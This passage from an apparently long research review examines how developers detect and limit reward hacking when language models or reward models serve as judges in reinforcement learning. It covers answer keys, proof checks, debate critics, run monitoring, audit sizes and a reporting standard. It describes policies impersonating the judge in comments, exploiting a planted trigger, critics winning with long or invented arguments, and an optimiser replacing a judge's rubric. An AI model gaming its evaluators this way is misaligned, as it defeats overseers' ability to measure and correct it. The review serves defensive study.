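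Nguyen and colleagues designed their method to match reward models to tasks, not to prevent exploitation. It favours whichever reward model's preferences the policy learns most easily, and a simple bias can be very easy to learn. They also trained the policy in a few rounds on pairs of better and worse answers, instead of using online reinforcement learning.

Another option is to keep the judge and vary its instructions. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training AI agents, can pick the judge's prompt at random on each call so that a policy can't adapt to one wording. This might average out the effects of wording that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured, but any bias the judge has under every wording would remain. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also varies the rubric rather than the judge during reinforcement learning.

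The table lists where researchers have tested each design in reinforcement learning. A dash means that the design appears to be untested.

| Design | With reward models | With language models as judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | Coste; Eisenstein | Rentschler and Roberts |
| Median or majority vote | Eisenstein | Yue and Vance |
| Trimmed mean | – | – |
| Minimum | Coste | – |
| Disagreement penalty | Coste; Eisenstein | – |
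| CARE | – | – |
| Judge picked at random | – | – |

The minimum and the disagreement penalty, which best resisted the three-judge exploit, are among the rules that have not been tested on language-model judges. Cost is one reason for these gaps. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considered training against a jury but used a single judge, because more calls to outside models would have made training slower and more expensive. A run like DeepSeek's, which used about nine million scores, would need about 45 million with a panel of five judges.

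## What checks from outside the panel add

Finding an error that every judge shares requires an outside check, such as an answer key, a formal proof or a human audit. These checks usually cost more than a judge's score, so developers need to know how few are enough.

### A correct checker on some of the steps

Egashira and colleagues repeated some of their arithmetic runs with planted errors, this time using the correct checker at regular intervals. When the error had caused a plateau, using the correct checker on one step in ten turned the plateau into a delay. When the error had caused a collapse, one step in ten only slowed it a little, and preventing it took the correct checker on every second step.

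A likely reason is that GRPO learns only from groups whose scores differ. A policy on a plateau still gets about 60% of its answers right. If all questions are equally hard, about 84% of its groups of four contain both right and wrong answers, so it can learn from most of the groups that the correct checker scores. A collapsed policy that gets 0.6% right has a right answer in only about 2% of its groups, and the correct checker gives every answer in the other groups a zero. The correct checker therefore has to be used often enough to keep accuracy from falling that far.

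In most cases the policy kept using the trigger. A right answer that contains the trigger passes with both checkers, so nothing discourages the trigger, and the policy learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then passed every answer and so gave no training signal. With the correct checker used on one step in ten, a 500-step run would have only about 50 useful steps, which explains the delay. A developer who later dropped the correct checker would have no working reward.

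### Spending a small budget of correct answers

A developer can also choose which questions to check. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, obtained correct answers for 20% of the training questions. For the rest, they based the reward on the policy's own majority answer instead of a judge. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Source of the answer key | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
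| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Correct answers for a random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers for a chosen 20% | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Correct answers for every question | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

The chosen 20% of questions closed 55% to 88% of the gap between majority answers and a full answer key. A random 20% closed almost none of it, because wrong majority answers to the other questions still misled the policy. Training on the random 20% alone worked better than also training on the others.

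The method values a correct answer by how much it would change the group's advantages:

value = √(sum of squared changes in advantage)

Suppose five of eight answers are 12 and three are 15. If 12 is right, the label changes nothing, so its value is 0. If both are wrong, the true advantages are all zero and the value is 2.8. If 15 is right, every advantage changes sign and the value is 5.7. The best labels to buy are therefore those for questions where a minority of the policy's answers are right.

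Nobody knows this value before buying the label, so small classifiers predict it from signals such as how the policy's answers cluster and how long they are. The method uses the majority answer where it looks reliable, buys labels where the predicted value is highest, and drops the remaining questions. Dropping questions seems to matter a lot. A version that was given each label's exact value, but kept the majority answer for every unlabeled question, closed at most 37% of the gap. The researchers also aimed for the best checkpoint of each run, and finding that checkpoint requires some correct answers.

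In mathematics, a proof can replace a purchased label. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes eight answers to a question, and a program translates the question and the majority answer into the formal language Lean and looks for a proof. If it finds one, the answers that match the majority get the reward. If it doesn't, the majority answer gets a small penalty, and the other answers get more or less reward depending on how many of them agree. Each group of eight answers needs only one proof attempt. The table gives average scores on nine tests, five of them in mathematics.

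| Reward | Qwen3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority answer | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Language-model judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Majority answer with proof check | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| Answer key | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

The proof check matched the answer key, but its lead of 1.0 to 2.3 points over the judge is less certain. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer when the proof failed. By their formula, this gives the same rewards as plain majority voting, since the majority answer earns 1 whether or not the proof succeeds. Yet the scores were 0.4 to 7.3 points lower than with plain majority voting. Unless the two setups differed in some other way, repeated runs can vary by more than the proof check's lead. Some of the low scores came from runs that collapsed, though, and stable runs probably vary less.

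The proof check also made mistakes. For every 100 right answers in the training data, it accepted 88, along with about 16 wrong ones. The judge accepted 96, along with about 31 wrong ones. Lean checks only that the proof proves the formal statement, so a wrong answer can pass if that statement mistranslates the question.

### A critic that argues against the answer

In debate training, a second player, the critic, argues against each answer before the judge decides. This is a weaker check than an answer key because the judge still sets the reward, but it doesn't require anyone to supply correct answers.

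Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model as both the policy, which answered the problems, and the critic, which critiqued the answers, at the same time. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. It voted eight times on each answer, and the policy's reward was the share of votes in favour, while the critic's was the share against. In the baseline runs, the judge saw the answer without a critique.

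Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with an answer key as the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. Debate made a larger difference after the peak, keeping accuracy near its high and the judge reliable for much longer. Baseline accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became steadily less correlated with the truth. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

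The baseline policy had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the policy didn't develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

The critic, however, learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a length limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques, and accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper. The main runs therefore limited critiques to 150 words, which may be too short to explain a subtle mistake. Even then, the critic used bold type and capitals and demanded that the judge reject the answer.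 Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't mind a dishonest critic in principle, because only the policy's first answer is used after training.

When the researchers weakened the judge by taking away most of its reasoning, the critic began inventing quotations. Letting the policy reply to the critique made up for much of the judge's weakness. Training with debate is also slower, partly because only about half of each batch trains the policy to solve problems. Early tests with a critic that didn't learn alongside the policy did no better than the baseline.

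### Monitoring a run in progress

A developer who can't afford to include outside checks in the reward can still use them to see whether the judge is working. The simplest way is to mark a sample of the policy's current outputs accurately and plot their accuracy beside the judge's reward. With 800 outputs marked at each of two checkpoints, a change in accuracy of more than about five percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The same marks give the judge's current false positive and false negative rates. In Zhou's self-judging runs, those rates would have shown J falling almost to zero.

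The sample also needs a breakdown by category, or it could miss a loss like that of the former-state capitals in Yue and Vance's runs. Those capitals made up 17 of the 750 training questions, so a random sample of 300 would contain about seven.

Wang and colleagues planted single biases in a rubric judge and tested whether a language-model agent could detect exploitation from the training logs alone. The agent had access to the prompts, rubrics, outputs and total scores, but not to which part of a score came from the planted bonus. It compared early outputs with late ones, guessed what the policy was exploiting, measured how common the exploit had become and searched for the training step where it began.

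The agent flagged all six exploited runs, and its best version's estimate of when exploitation began was off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that read outputs one at a time missed three of the six runs, probably because a single self-praising answer looks harmless until you see that all the recent answers praise themselves. General-purpose coding agents also flagged every run, but one of them put the start at step 158 when exploitation began at step 460, which is closer to a false alarm than an early warning. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test doesn't measure how often the agent would flag a clean run.

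Each run also had only one strong bias, and real exploits may be harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi describe a detector for cheating by coding agents that improved when it compared ten attempts at a time but still did poorly on cheats that depended on the meaning of the code.

### How large an audit must be

Suppose reviewers check 300 bad outputs and find that the judge accepted none. If the judge's false positive rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is 0.99%, so the reviewers can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of bad outputs.

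| Bad outputs checked, none accepted | False positive rate is below | Outputs to mark if 20% are bad | Outputs to mark if 5% are bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 500 | 2,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,500 | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 15,000 | 60,000 |

If the judge accepted one of the 300 bad outputs, the limit would rise to about 1.6%. The last two columns show that audits take more work as the policy improves, because bad outputs become harder to find. Establishing the 1% limit separately for each of 20 categories takes 6,000 bad outputs.

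The limit applies only to the kind of outputs the reviewers sampled. Suppose one bad output in 10,000 contains a phrase the judge always accepts. An audit of 300 bad outputs has a 97% chance of missing the phrase, and its conclusion would still be correct, because the false positive rate is far below 1%. But if half of the outputs in a run with nine million scores are bad, the phrase will appear about 450 times even before training makes it more common. If the policy learns to use it every time, the false positive rate becomes 100%. No number of clean outputs from the old policy can rule this out, nor can a fixed set of marked answers like an exam board's seeds.

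Audits therefore have to be repeated often on fresh outputs. In Egashira and colleagues' near-miss runs, the false positive rate was close to 100% by about step 50. Developers can also search for outputs that fool the judge before the policy finds them, but they may miss some. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that its developers retrained on tricks they had discovered. Its false positives during training fell from an average of 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented every collapse. A new search then found other tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

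### A proposed reporting standard

Published experiments often leave out the figures needed to tell whether a judge failed. Gupta and Joshi propose a minimum set of figures that researchers should report.

| What to report | Problem it can expose |
| --- | --- |
| The judge's version and settings, and separately those of the grader used for the final test | Results that depend on the choice of grader |
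| False positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, with deliberate attacks on the judge | Errors that grow as the policy changes |
| True reward beside the judge's reward, for the best and final checkpoints and over several runs | Falling quality behind a rising score |
| More than one model family, a run with random rewards and test questions newer than the model | Gains that almost any reward would produce |
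| Results for each category and problem | Losses hidden in an average |
| For self-generated answer keys, how often the rewards are right as well as the answers | A misleading picture of the training signal |
| Checked reference answers, with the judge's verdicts and the code published | Mistakes in the answer key |

Self-generated answer keys can produce mostly correct rewards even when most of the keys are wrong. At the start of one run, only 37% of the majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were, because a wrong answer rarely matches a wrong majority answer and so is still marked wrong.

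The list doesn't include a maximum acceptable level for the error rates. Measuring them only at the start and end of a run is enough to interpret a finished experiment, but it reveals problems that began mid-run too late to save the run.

### Tasks without an answer key

One objection to relying on outside checks is that they are scarcest where developers most need AI judges. Kenton and colleagues kept correct answers out of their debate training because a developer who had those answers would use them as the reward.

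An audit needs far fewer accurate scores than training does, so a company that can't have experts score nine million answers may be able to pay for 1,500. But experts disagree about open-ended work. If one reviewer has a reliability of 0.3, as at NeurIPS, the average of five independent reviewers has a reliability of only 0.68. Audits will therefore work better for failures that reviewers can confirm, such as an invented rule or a false claim, than for general quality. Some outputs are also too long to read. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that a single attempt by an AI agent can run to millions of tokens, and they expect people to design the rules of the debate and audit the results instead of scoring outputs themselves.

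Simple programs can also check parts of a task that has no answer key. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes systems in which one language model, the optimiser, rewrote another's instructions to raise its score, mostly for reviewing contracts. In an early version, the optimiser replaced a judge's whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies became unreadable, the software recorded a default score of 3 out of 5, and the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was close to the human average. Wahi now lets mechanical checks overrule a language model's approval, but never lets a model's approval overrule a failed check. The tests also include cases that no honest system can pass, so a perfect score is a sign of cheating. These checks can catch broken or dishonest answers, but can't show that an answer is good.

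Outside labels can also be wrong or scarce. Wahi's optimiser deleted correct rules so that its answers would match one corrupted label. In a test of code quality, engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 code directories. A language model tuned to match their scores labelled the other 39, because otherwise there would have been no test.

For open-ended tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a stronger judge, kept out of training, in place of ground truth. This works only if the stronger judge has different weaknesses from the training judge. The gold judge in Liu and colleagues' experiments did not meet this condition.

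Developers could instead test a method on mathematics and then use it where answers can't be checked. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question about their work is whether debate's benefits carry over in this way. They warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one when a question has no definite answer.
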